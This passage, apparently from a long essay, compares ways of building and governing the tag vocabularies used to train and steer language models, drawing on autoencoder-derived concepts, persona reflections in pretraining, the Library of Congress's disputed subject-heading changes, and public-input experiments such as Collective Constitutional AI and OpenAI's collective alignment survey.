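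The raw features came from Gemma and its autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. They conclude that a set of these features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A vocabulary taken from a model therefore depends partly on the random starting values used to train the autoencoder.

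Differences between training runs may matter less for common subjects. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs account for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording. Castillo and colleagues took their tags from a single autoencoder, so their results can't show which of the 844 units would reappear in a second run.

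GPT-5.6 Luna's judgement of quality is easier to check. The researchers inspected 150 features and agreed with the model on about 80%. They do not report whether the roughly 30 disagreements arose because it was too strict or too lenient. It might fail to detect the pattern in examples of a dialect's grammar, or of a custom that few English pages describe, and so reject the feature. This is a guess. The same model also rated the steering tests, so a weakness in its judgement could affect both the vocabulary and its evaluation.

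Many of the descriptions that came with the features were wrong or empty, and the team wrote new ones after Luna had made its selection. The later steps produced 951 units with the original descriptions and 844 with the new ones.

The frequency limits certainly removed some features, but the paper doesn't say which. The corpus had about 420 million segments, so a feature could be active in 4,000 of them and still fall below the lower limit. That limit allows much rarer subjects than WebOrganizer's broad topics do, but it could still exclude the customs of regions that the English web covers thinly. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) looked for text on a range of cultural topics in two large web collections, one of them FineWeb-Edu's parent. It found some text for every combination of topic and region, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

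The upper limit may have brought back the problem of the unmarked default. A feature that is active in more than half of all segments might correspond to a trait of the whole corpus, such as an explanatory tone. Without a unit for that trait, an operator can't directly reduce it.

Merging by description can lose distinctions too. The unit with 176 features is active if any of them is, so an operator can't select just one. Two features could also have similar descriptions but opposite uses, such as deceiving people and warning them about deception. The failure with negative descriptions suggests that comparing descriptions can match the subject but miss negation, though no one has shown that it merged such a pair here. AO3's guidelines tell volunteers to keep identity terms separate unless they are sure, and the team describes no such exception.

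After the first filter, the cap on active units removed the most material. Of the 16,261 features that passed the filter, 9,053 (56%) belong to none of the 844 units. Without the cap, an average segment would have had 423 active clusters. Castillo and colleagues describe most of these as generic, so the cap probably removed more broad qualities of writing than rare subjects. But the selection program rewards coverage of the corpus, so it may also drop clusters that cover very few segments. The selected units scored 0.643 for coverage, compared with 0.613 when the team just dropped the most frequent clusters.

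### Building the list from free tags

A developer can also let a language model tag documents freely and build the vocabulary from those tags. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes this method for Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts that operators can amplify or suppress. Guide Labs decided against using autoencoder features, which are patterns in a model's activations, because they may not match anything a person would recognise or any subject in the new model's training data.

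Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. A program grouped these into 80,000 clusters, which should put similar tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. The team dropped about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not seem to belong together and merged near-duplicates among the rest, leaving about 33,600 concepts, 40 times the number of units in MANCELLE-3B.

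Mistral Small also checked whether the clusters were coherent and named them, so one model's judgements about what belongs together affected every step. For some categories, the team wrote fixed lists instead of extracting them this way: tone (about 80 labels), references to demographic groups (38) and matters relevant to alignment (8). People still chose the categories for describing groups and dangerous behaviour, where disagreement is most likely.

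### Website addresses as tags

Developers can tag each document with its web address instead of writing a list of tags, as Keskar and colleagues did for part of their data and Gao and colleagues did with MeCo. A new site's address serves as its tag, so nobody has to decide what the site is about.

When a page's web address serves as its tag, website owners do the grouping without knowing it. If the developer uses only the domain name, a cooking blog gets its own tag, while everything on Wikipedia shares one. A subject scattered over thousands of sites has no tag of its own. Addresses contain some cultural information, since *FineWeb-CLaR* used them to work out which region a page came from. But a community that publishes mainly on a large international platform would share its tag with everyone else there. Full addresses separate pages more finely, but an operator has to know or invent an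 address similar to those of the right pages.

### Synopses and first-person reflections

Free text is another way to do without a list. The synopses that Rallio proposed for LAION can mention subjects that no tag covers. But they bring back the vocabulary problem that Furnas and colleagues measured, because an operator has to guess which words the labelling model would have used. If that model habitually leaves out some aspect of a text, such as who is speaking, there is no list in which people could notice the missing category.

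A more recent method, from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), adds opinions instead of summaries. It aims to teach a model the values of its future assistant from the start of training. The team wrote a constitution, a set of numbered articles about how the assistant should behave. A language model then read the beginning of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing the articles that applied. The team inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a special marker for the assistant's voice.

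About 10% of the documents, or 51.4 million, received a reflection. Measured in tokens, half of this text was everything a classifier had rated harmful, and half was a random sample of harmless documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. The team trained the model on both the documents and the reflections, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice.

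Unlike a tag in conditional training, each reflection comes after the text it is about, and users can request only one voice. The marker works like a single tag whose meaning comes from the reflections.

The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky option less often than an ordinary model, by about 18 percentage points, in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. A model given the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining showed no such improvement. But the late reflections worked at least as well as the early ones in helping the model resist prompts designed to extract harmful answers.

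The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the reflections. It was also much smaller, about 2 points, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a fifth as much text. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage grows with scale, but they tested only two model sizes, and they compared the probabilities of set answers rather than observing what the models did.

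One of the team's smaller experiments is relevant to LAION's idea. When the team replaced the reflections with summaries, or wrote the reflections in the third person, the model followed the constitution barely better than an ordinary model did. So describing a text did little to teach values, although a synopsis might still work for choosing a subject or style.

The reflections are free text, but they cite a fixed list of numbered articles from a constitution. The model card for dlab-spp's *mt 3b base* mentions special tokens for the constitution, and the model learned to use the article numbers much as it would learn tags. For each of five articles in turn, the team removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited it. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. If the developers later split or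 renumbered an article, they would have to correct the reflections that cite it and train again.

The classifier that picked out harmful documents was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest severity rating. It confirmed the rating for 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless. Typical mistakes included flagging source code and safety data sheets. Minder and colleagues could accept this because a harmless page only received a reflection it did not need. In conditional training, the same mistakes would tag safety data sheets as "bad".

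Six reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, made 120 assessments of 83 samples to help choose the model that would write the reflections. The team used these assessments to adjust the instructions for another language model, Kimi K2.5, until its verdicts matched the reviewers' about 80% of the time. They then used Kimi to compare the candidates and chose Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It wrote all 51.4 million reflections, using instructions that an automated process had refined to get favourable verdicts from Kimi.

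## How official subject headings are changed, delayed and blocked

Hand-written and extracted vocabularies both need revising. The Library of Congress has a written procedure for changing its subject headings. Most proposals go through it with little public attention, but a few have involved Congress or the president. In those cases, officials slowed the procedure, sped it up or skipped part of it.

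### From proposal to approved heading

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library of Congress's own cataloguers proposed headings. Since about 1993, other libraries have proposed them through the Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO), and members of the public can email suggestions. The Library reports that its policy specialists review thousands of proposals a year and accept most of them.

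A proposer first checks that no existing heading covers the subject, then researches the words people use for it. Citing only the book that prompted the proposal is seldom enough. The proposer might also cite a science encyclopedia for a scientific topic, or may need the wording of statutes for a legal one.

The Library then puts the proposal on a monthly "tentative list" and takes comments by email for about a month. Anyone may comment, including lawmakers. Afterwards the specialists accept the proposal (sometimes with their own changes), send it back for more work, or reject it. Accepted headings go on an approved list. The Library publishes reasons only for the rest, in a "Summary of Decisions", so it can approve a controversial heading without explaining why.

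Violet Fox, a medical librarian at Northwestern University who regularly proposes headings, writes in the blog post *Library of Congress* (2026) that a revision usually takes a few months and a complex one can take six months or longer.

### The first attempt to replace "Illegal aliens"

In 2014 a student immigration group at Dartmouth College, whose members included Óscar Rubén Cornejo Cásares and Melissa Padilla, asked the college library to stop using the heading "Illegal aliens" and to describe immigrants as "undocumented". Because the heading came from the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), the students and a Dartmouth librarian, John DeSantis, sent five proposals to the Library of Congress that June. *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes*, by George, Grant and colleagues, describes what happened next.

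The Library rejected the proposals in December. It called "Illegal aliens" "an inherently legal heading" and preferred legal terminology for it. It also said that mixing legal and non-legal concepts would make the list harder to maintain and apply.

Supporters of the change then went to the American Library Association (ALA). In January 2016 its council voted almost unanimously for a resolution to replace the heading, which it described as "dehumanizing, offensive, and inflammatory". That March the Library of Congress reversed its decision and announced that it would cancel "Illegal aliens" and use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead. Cataloguers could assign both to a book about people living in a country illegally.

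### Congress intervenes

Within weeks Diane Black, a Republican representative from Tennessee, introduced the "Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act", which would have made the Library keep "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens". The House never voted on it.

Opponents also tried to use the Library's funding bill, to which House appropriators added an instruction that the Library should, "to the extent practicable", keep certain headings that matched the terms in Title 8 of the US Code, which covers immigration. Representative Tom Graves defended the instruction in the House, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz argued that Congress should not interfere in the Library's headings. The House passed the bill with the instruction in it.

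The final wording, which appeared in the Congressional Record in May 2017, directed the Library to publish its process for changing headings and no longer specified which terms to keep. It called for the process to be "clearly defined, transparent" and open to stakeholders, including those in Congress. The Library was to consider current statutes and other legal sources, as well as reference works, websites and the titles in its own collection.

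George and colleagues cite a legal researcher, Lo, who thought this wording favoured legal terms. But the wording did not rank the sources, so the Library could apparently have gone ahead with the change. Instead it paused. It had said in May 2016 that it would take comments on the proposal, but it set no deadline for them. When library associations asked for a timetable in June 2019, it declined to give one, and because it had neither approved nor rejected the change, it had no decision to explain.

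In November 2021, as Bailund and colleagues recount, the Library replaced "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". This came more than seven years after the first proposal and more than five and a half years after the Library had announced almost the same change. The 2016 plan had used "Unauthorized immigration" instead of "Illegal immigration". The new heading for people no longer called them illegal, but critics complained that "Illegal immigration" still treated undocumented immigrants as criminals.

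### Statutory terms against common usage

The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which supported Black's bill, called the change "blatant capitulation to political correctness", as quoted in *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in "immigration" imbroglio* (2016) in *C&RL News*, a magazine for academic librarians.

The argument for this was serious. The Library's own guidance directs cataloguers to statutes for legal topics, and the Library had relied on that preference when it turned the students down. Headings that match the code help lawyers find earlier cases on the same concept, and they are also useful to members of Congress, whom the Library exists to serve. A cataloguer who drops a statutory term because it offends people could also seem to be taking a side in a dispute that lawmakers have not settled.

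The students' preferred term, "undocumented immigrants", was also too narrow because it doesn't cover, for example, people who came as visitors and never meant to settle. An ALA working group that wanted the change accepted this and recommended more specific headings for books about people who were not immigrants.

The presidents of the ALA and its cataloguing division replied to the House appropriators in April 2016. They argued that the Library had followed its normal process and that literary warrant supported the change, since the Associated Press, for example, had recently stopped using "illegal alien". They also argued that "illegal" and "alien" had become pejorative when applied to people, with nativist and racist associations.

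A cross-reference from the statutory term would meet most of the lawyers' needs, whereas keeping the heading means that readers who find "Illegal aliens" insulting still see it on every record that uses it. The charge of taking sides is harder to answer, but keeping the heading after the students objected was also a political choice.

### What libraries did in the meantime

Libraries did not have to wait, because each controls its own catalogue. In September and October 2019, George and colleagues surveyed libraries about local changes and received 40 responses. They advertised the survey on cataloguers' mailing lists and approached several libraries that they had heard were making changes, so the results show what some libraries did but not how common local changes were.

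Some libraries replaced the heading in their records, some added a local heading beside it, and others changed the heading's entry in their catalogue software or search tool. Adding a heading was quicker than revising one, and the added heading survived when a library imported a newer version of a record, which would overwrite other edits. But readers could still see the term the library was trying to remove.

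Most of those who added a term chose "Undocumented immigrants" and used it in related headings too, so that "Women illegal aliens" became "Women undocumented immigrants". Respondents replaced "Alien detention centers" with different terms, including "Immigrant detention centers", "Noncitizen detention centers" and "Undocumented immigrant centers", so someone searching several catalogues would need to try them all. While making the changes, some libraries also discovered that cataloguers had mistakenly used "Aliens" for books about extraterrestrials.

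Berman's library had switched to "Undocumented workers" by 1981. He thought far more libraries should have acted on their own in 2016, and blamed their failure to do so on deference to the Library of Congress.

### "Gulf of America" and "Mount McKinley"

In early 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Names That Honor American Greatness", that renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Alaskan mountain Denali. The Library of Congress responded with 45 proposed revisions. Its *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2 (February 13, 2025)* (2025) set a deadline of 18 February for comments. Fox reports that the usual comment period is three weeks, but that the Library announced this list only on the morning of the 18th. Librarians in earlier time zones had no chance to respond. A notice on the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse, *And this is what it can look like*, asked whether anyone had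 seen a one-day comment period before.

Twenty of the 45 revisions renamed a heading, and most of the others adjusted cross-references to match. The broader term for Mexico's Bay of Campeche changed from "Mexico, Gulf of" to "America, Gulf of". A heading for Second World War campaigns in the Gulf also took the new name. The old names remained as cross-references.

The head of the Library's policy division said that the Library defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, the federal body that standardises place names. An existing Library of Congress guide for cataloguers requires US place names to follow the federal database and allows a country's name to change only when the Board recognises the new one. Fox, who strongly opposed the revisions, agreed that following the Board was standard practice and objected mainly to the speed.

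The rule leaves some room for judgement. Matthew Haugen, a cataloguer at Columbia University whom Fox quotes, looked up the manual sheet that the Library cited. The sheet gives preference to the Board's decision for almost all names, but adds that "catalogers should also consult other standard authorities". The Library also sometimes departs from the Board, for instance by using "Great Britain" rather than "United Kingdom".

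On the day comments were due, Lantrip (2025), in *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress*, sent other Oregon librarians a colleague's protest as a model. The colleague argued that cataloguing should make things easier to find, and that people at home and abroad still used the old names. Fox likewise argued that headings should reflect the most common term. The ALA had made a similar argument from literary warrant against "Illegal aliens" in 2016.

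The Library of Congress approved the new names for both the Gulf and the mountain despite the objections. Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026), a conference abstract, dates the approval to 14 March, less than a month after the announcement. Fox could not tell whether members of Congress had asked for the change or the Library's leaders had acted on their own to avoid trouble. She suspected the latter, and called it "anticipatory obedience".

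### "Lake America"

The next change happened even faster. On 27 August 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". Two days later the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced in *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) that it had made the change in the federal database of foreign place names.

The Library scheduled its own change on 3 September and approved it on 11 September, this time without taking comments. The *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) cites a 1947 law meant to stop federal departments from using different names for the same place. The quoted passage supports adopting the Board's name but has no bearing on whether the public may comment first. Skipping comments is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 wording, which called for a process open to stakeholders.

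Canada's national library announced on 25 September that its staff would stop assigning the American heading and use "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" instead, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026). It could do this within two weeks because it already maintained a supplementary list, Canadian Subject Headings, which other libraries can download.

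A post on the blog Everybody's Libraries explains that few libraries can afford their own system of headings, and that the benefits of a shared system usually outweigh the harm of a poorly chosen term. The blogger still refused to adopt "Lake America" in the catalogue he runs, because few people would search for it. Fox points out that some libraries lack the staff or software to make even one such exception.

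### Why other proposals waited a year

The Gulf headings were approved within weeks, but many ordinary proposals from 2025 were still undecided in 2026. The *Tentative Monthly List 03 LCSH (March 2025)* (2025) includes "Bioengineers", "Snowball fights" and "Yezidi Genocide, Iraq, 2014". It would give "Día de los Muertos" its own heading instead of a cross-reference to "All Souls' Day", and remove the word "Cult" from the headings for two Nigerian religious groups. The *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025) would change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month".

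Those two lists contain proposals from other libraries, but the *Tentative Monthly List 07 LCSH 4 (July 2025)* (2025) contains proposals from inside the Library, so its own staff had to wait too. "AI art" appears on the *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH (December 2025)* (2025). By the following summer, the *Tentative Monthly List 08 LCSH (August 2026)* (2026) and the regular *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH (September 2026)* (2026) again had deadlines in the same month.

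| Tentative list | Last day for comments |
|---|---|
| February 2025, Gulf and Denali | 18 February 2025 |
| March 2025, outside proposals | 23 March 2026 |
| May 2025, outside proposals | 23 March 2026 |
| July 2025, internal proposals | 27 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 1 April 2026 |
| August 2026 | 24 August 2026 |
| September 2026, regular list | 21 September 2026 |
| September 2026, Lake Ontario | No comments taken |

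Bailund and colleagues attribute the delay to the Library's move to a new catalogue system, which put most SACO work on hold during 2025. The Library may not have opened the March 2025 list for comment until 2026, so the late deadlines don't necessarily mean that people had a year to comment. It was evidently still editing the list in 2026, because the list contains a record number from that year and one revision note dated 2026, though most of the notes are dated April 2025.

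The migration is an ordinary explanation for the backlog, and nothing suggests that the Library held those proposals back because of their content. But the migration doesn't explain the same-day deadline in February 2025, or the lack of a comment period in September 2026, even though that month's regular list had one.

### Reasons for rejecting a heading

The disputes over immigration and place names became public because politicians took part. Most rejected proposals get much less attention. For *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*, Bailund and colleagues read the Library's Summaries of Decisions from July 2005 to December 2024, along with cataloguers' discussions of them, and looked for patterns in the reasons. These are some of their examples:

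| Rejected proposal | Year | The Library's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water scarcity | 2008 | "Water-supply" requires no judgement about how much water there is |
| Food deserts | 2014 | "Food security" covers the lack of food as well |
| Genocide denial | 2017 | A work about denial is still about "Genocide" |
| Jim Crow laws | 2019 | Cataloguers might use it only when the phrase was in a title |
| Juvenile prisoners, to replace "Juvenile delinquents" | 2020 | Checking all the old records would be practically impossible |
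| Redlining | 2024 | Separate headings for each kind of financial discrimination are more specific |

Some of these reasons have merit. A reader finds studies of shortage and abundance together under "Water-supply", and cataloguers don't have to decide whether a region has too little water. After rejecting "Genocide denial", the Library created the heading "Denialism" for cataloguers to combine with "Genocide". Correcting old records is also costly.

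The Library of Congress did not apply its reasons for rejecting headings evenly. In 2011 it turned down "Butch/femme (Gender identity)" as too narrow for a general list, although LCSH has headings such as "Madagascar hissing cockroaches as pets" and "Photography of albatrosses". It accepted a version of the heading the next year. In 2020 it rejected "White fragility", saying that no heading ascribed an emotion or personality trait to a particular race or ethnic group. Bailund and colleagues found one, "Post-apartheid depression", which concerns white Afrikaners and had been in the list since 2010.

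The study does not count the rejections under each reason or compare them with the much larger number of approvals, so it can't show how often the Library treats such subjects unfairly. One of its authors, Tina Gross, also submitted the 2016 ALA resolution on "Illegal aliens" and led the working group that followed. But the examples come from the Library's published decisions, so others can check them.

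### "White flight" and enforced neutrality

Bailund and colleagues examine one rejected proposal in detail. In 2024 a group of cataloguers who specialise in African American subjects proposed the heading "White flight" for the movement of white residents out of areas where Black people were buying homes. They cited a history of Atlanta with the phrase in its title, two encyclopedias and Wikipedia.

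The Library replied that LCSH had no pattern for headings that combined a migration with its social cause. It thought starting one, "particularly in this case", would conflict with its preference for neutral terms. Cataloguers on a mailing list answered that "Amenity migration" and the heading for the Great Migration of African Americans already did this. The Library did not respond or change its decision.

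The preference for neutral terms comes from H 204, an instruction sheet in which the Library asks for "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". Bailund and colleagues trace the sheet, first released in 2017, to the dispute over "Illegal aliens" and Congress's demand for a transparent process. The sheet then gave the Library grounds for refusing a term in a different dispute over political language.

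They argue that the sheet confuses "neutral" with "unbiased". A term that takes no side and offends nobody can still be biased if it hides what happened. "White flight" names the race of the people who moved and implies a motive. A general heading for internal migration would avoid offence, but it would leave out what the historians were writing about. They use "enforced neutrality" to mean that the Library keeps such terms out through the approval process, which in their view favours people who would prefer not to discuss racism.

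The Library can also soften a heading it accepts. The proposers of "Blackface" wanted it under "Racism in popular culture", with a note that such portrayals were meant to insult people of African descent. The Library put it under "Impersonation" instead, with a note describing a caricature done with makeup, mannerisms and speech. Readers can find the books, but the entry leaves out why the practice is objectionable.

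One difficulty with the argument against neutrality is that somebody still has to decide which judgements a heading may express. Bailund and colleagues would give more weight to sources from the people a heading describes and let outside advisers share in decisions. This would change who makes the judgement, but the advisers could disagree, and a later administration could replace them.

The Library sometimes reverses a refusal. It rejected "White privilege" in 2011 and 2016, then accepted "White privilege (Social structure)" in 2022. It also approved several large revisions that cataloguers had proposed, including the change from "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons" in 2023. Its specialists worked closely with the proposers on many of these projects.

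### How opposing sides used the same rules

The Library kept "Illegal aliens" in 2014 because it preferred the government's legal terms, and it adopted "Gulf of America" in 2025 because it preferred the government's place names. Many librarians consistently opposed both decisions because they wanted headings to follow common usage. Someone who thinks a national library should use official terms could just as consistently have supported both. People who want whichever rule produces the term they like would have had to change their argument between the two cases.

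Both sides also accused the Library of giving in to political pressure. Opponents of the change said the pressure in 2016 came from immigration activists, and Fox said the pressure in 2025 came from the president. Whether people see an outside demand as interference or legitimate input seems to depend a good deal on who makes it. Congress had itself asked to be among the stakeholders.

Control over timing mattered at least as much as the arguments. Supporters of changing the heading "Illegal aliens" had persuaded the Library of Congress by 2016, but it did not carry out its decision for more than five years. Opponents of "Gulf of America" had one day to present an argument based on usage, a kind of argument the Library had accepted in other cases.

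A longer comment period can affect the outcome. In November 2024 a tentative list included a proposal to rename "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" as "Gender-critical feminism", the name that members of the movement prefer. The proposal argued that the existing heading was a slur. The Library received more than 300 emails demanding that it reject the change, and it cited them in its published reasons for doing so. If the Library had closed comments on the day it announced the list, few of those emails would have arrived in time.

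## Who should decide changes to a model's tags

Many libraries share control over subject headings, but a developer that trains a model on tags can make all the equivalent decisions alone. The four decisions, which different people could make, are adding or removing tags, defining what a tag covers, choosing the labeller, and pinning tags when the model is in use.

The nearest precedents in AI concern written rules for a model's behaviour or categories for safety tests. None governs training tags, but they show who has held similar powers and what happened when outsiders had a say.

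### What each power controls

An operator can forbid deceit only if whoever adds tags has created one for it, and whoever defines that tag decides whether it includes white lies or advertisements that leave out something important.

Such definitions can contain major choices. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. The test's definition of defamation allows a chatbot to tell damaging lies about someone who has been dead for at least 25 years. Its definition of hate allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Another team could keep both categories but define either one differently.

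The choice of labeller matters even when everyone accepts the definition. Suppose 10,000 of a million sentences are deceitful. One labeller finds 70% of them and wrongly tags 0.1% of the honest sentences, so 88% of the sentences it tags are deceitful. A stricter one finds 95% but wrongly tags 3% of the honest sentences, so only 24% of the sentences it tags are deceitful. Forbidding the tag would suppress more deceit in a model trained with the stricter labeller, but it would also suppress a good deal of honest writing. MLCommons faced a similar choice and designed its automatic evaluator to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

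Developers can also share the power to pin tags. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's published rules for its models' behaviour include defaults, which operators and users can override, and hard rules, which they can't. A developer could likewise permanently forbid a tag for bomb-making instructions and let each operator set the tag for anger.

Dearnaley argued in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* that such flexibility would remove much of the appeal of open models with fewer restrictions, and so make AI easier to govern. But giving operators this power doesn't necessarily give it to users. For example, a company that runs a customer service chatbot pins the tags for all its customers.

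### The developer

The case for letting a developer decide is that it knows how its training works and pays for any change. OpenAI gives a further argument for internal control in its account of how it revises the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company argues that it needs many reviewers because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours, its training and the consequences in their head.

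OpenAI also rejects the idea that a sufficiently capable model could work out its own rules, because intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. The same argument limits the developer's claim to control tags. Engineers may know best whether a labeller can recognise misleading advertisements, but they cannot infer from that knowledge whether such advertisements should count as deceit.

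Developers also answer to few of the people their decisions affect. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of an experiment with public input, states that a small number of developers set most models' values, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in.

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec and invites criticism. People can then tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and the company says it has made many changes in response to feedback. People could scrutinise tags in the same way only if the developer published them too. OpenAI leaves implementation details, such as internal token formats, out of the Model Spec because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. A developer with a similar policy could redefine a training tag for deceit without changing its public rule against deceit.

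OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, but a new training tag may have to wait much longer, until the next full training run.

### A standards body

Librarians' argument for shared headings also applies to a standards body for tags. If several developers defined "hate" the same way, operators could move between models without learning a new vocabulary, and outsiders could compare the models. MLCommons hoped its hazard categories would give industry, academia and regulators a common language.

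Its test, AILuminate, has 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. MLCommons divided the equivalents of the four powers as follows:

| Power over tags | Equivalent in AILuminate | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing tags | Choosing the hazard categories | A working group, by consensus |
| Defining a tag | Writing the assessment standard | The working group, with advice from specialists |
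| Choosing the labeller | Choosing the evaluator models | MLCommons, which keeps the exact models secret |
| Pinning a tag | Leaving out sexual content or specialised advice | Whoever applies the standard |

Anyone could join the working group, but most of its members were researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team, though international, wrote its guidelines in American English, followed US cultural norms, and held no public comment period. The 12 categories leave out bias. A separate group was studying how to test for it, starting with stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking parts of US society.

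*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues more broadly that existing lists of AI harms mostly serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public. Its own list was tested with crowdsourced annotators as well as topic experts.

A standards body can let more people contribute. MLCommons (2026) describes a new system it is building during 2026 to maintain its test prompts. Contracted suppliers wrote the original prompts, but members of the public will be able to contribute after qualifying. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it. Qualified people will review difficult cases where the automatic evaluator's result is uncertain.

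This procedure covers the prompts but not the categories. When prompts leave the test, the system checks whether each of the 12 hazards still has enough prompts and requests new ones to fill any gaps. It has no step for splitting a hazard or adding another. The list has changed before, since *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) described 13 categories. A tag vocabulary would need a dated record for every category, like the one MLCommons plans for every prompt.

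### A representative panel

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) tried asking the public. CIP argues that public input is crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends.

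The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, to propose rules for a chatbot. They began with 21 examples from the researchers, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing rules. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that rule-based training could not meet, which left 275.

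A program then sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

score(s) = ∏_g P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and ∏_g means multiplying these probabilities across all groups. The program found two groups. Suppose one contains 80% of participants and the other 20%, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. Overall support is 84%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the smaller group's low agreement would have excluded this statement.

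Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The two sets shared about half their concepts, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine areas of a standard test and did about as well as the other in mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

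Defenders of the method call it a fair procedure and cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely accept as fair instead of the one true moral theory. Every participant could propose rules and vote, which no member of the public can do inside a company.

However, the scoring protects only minorities large enough to form a group. A religion followed by 0.2% of US adults would have about two members among the 1,002 people, so the program could not have given them a group of their own. A panel like this would be a poor way to decide whether that religion needs a tag.

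The method also selects for agreement, so it drops rules that divide the groups and would usually drop a contested tag too. It is better at finding a definition that most people accept than at settling a dispute between two definitions.

CIP had already tried something closer to choosing tags, in a pilot that asked the US public which AI risks mattered most so that the answers could inform tests and release decisions. CIP describes the pilot in OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* and calls the balance between public and expert input "a complicated design question".

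### What OpenAI's 2025 survey changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

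Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarizes the survey and its results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not manipulate particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Many supported allowing erotica for adults, which fitted OpenAI's earlier plans, but OpenAI put this off so it could develop safeguards first.

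OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision, because participants judged single answers and could not see what might happen if a campaign generated a million messages. But the company acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. A panel on tags could avoid that problem by voting on the final definition, with examples of documents the tag would and would not cover.

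In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, and a shorter version keeps up to four compatible ones for each prompt.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes both a request to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and a request to explain the Islamic context. The short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the participants' dominant views.

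Yet in a follow-up study, the short version matched the crowd's overall rankings in 76% of comparisons and the full version in 75%. An average score would therefore not have shown what the short version left out. Maintainers who merge proposals for a tag should keep the originals so that people can see which views the merge dropped.

### An elected government

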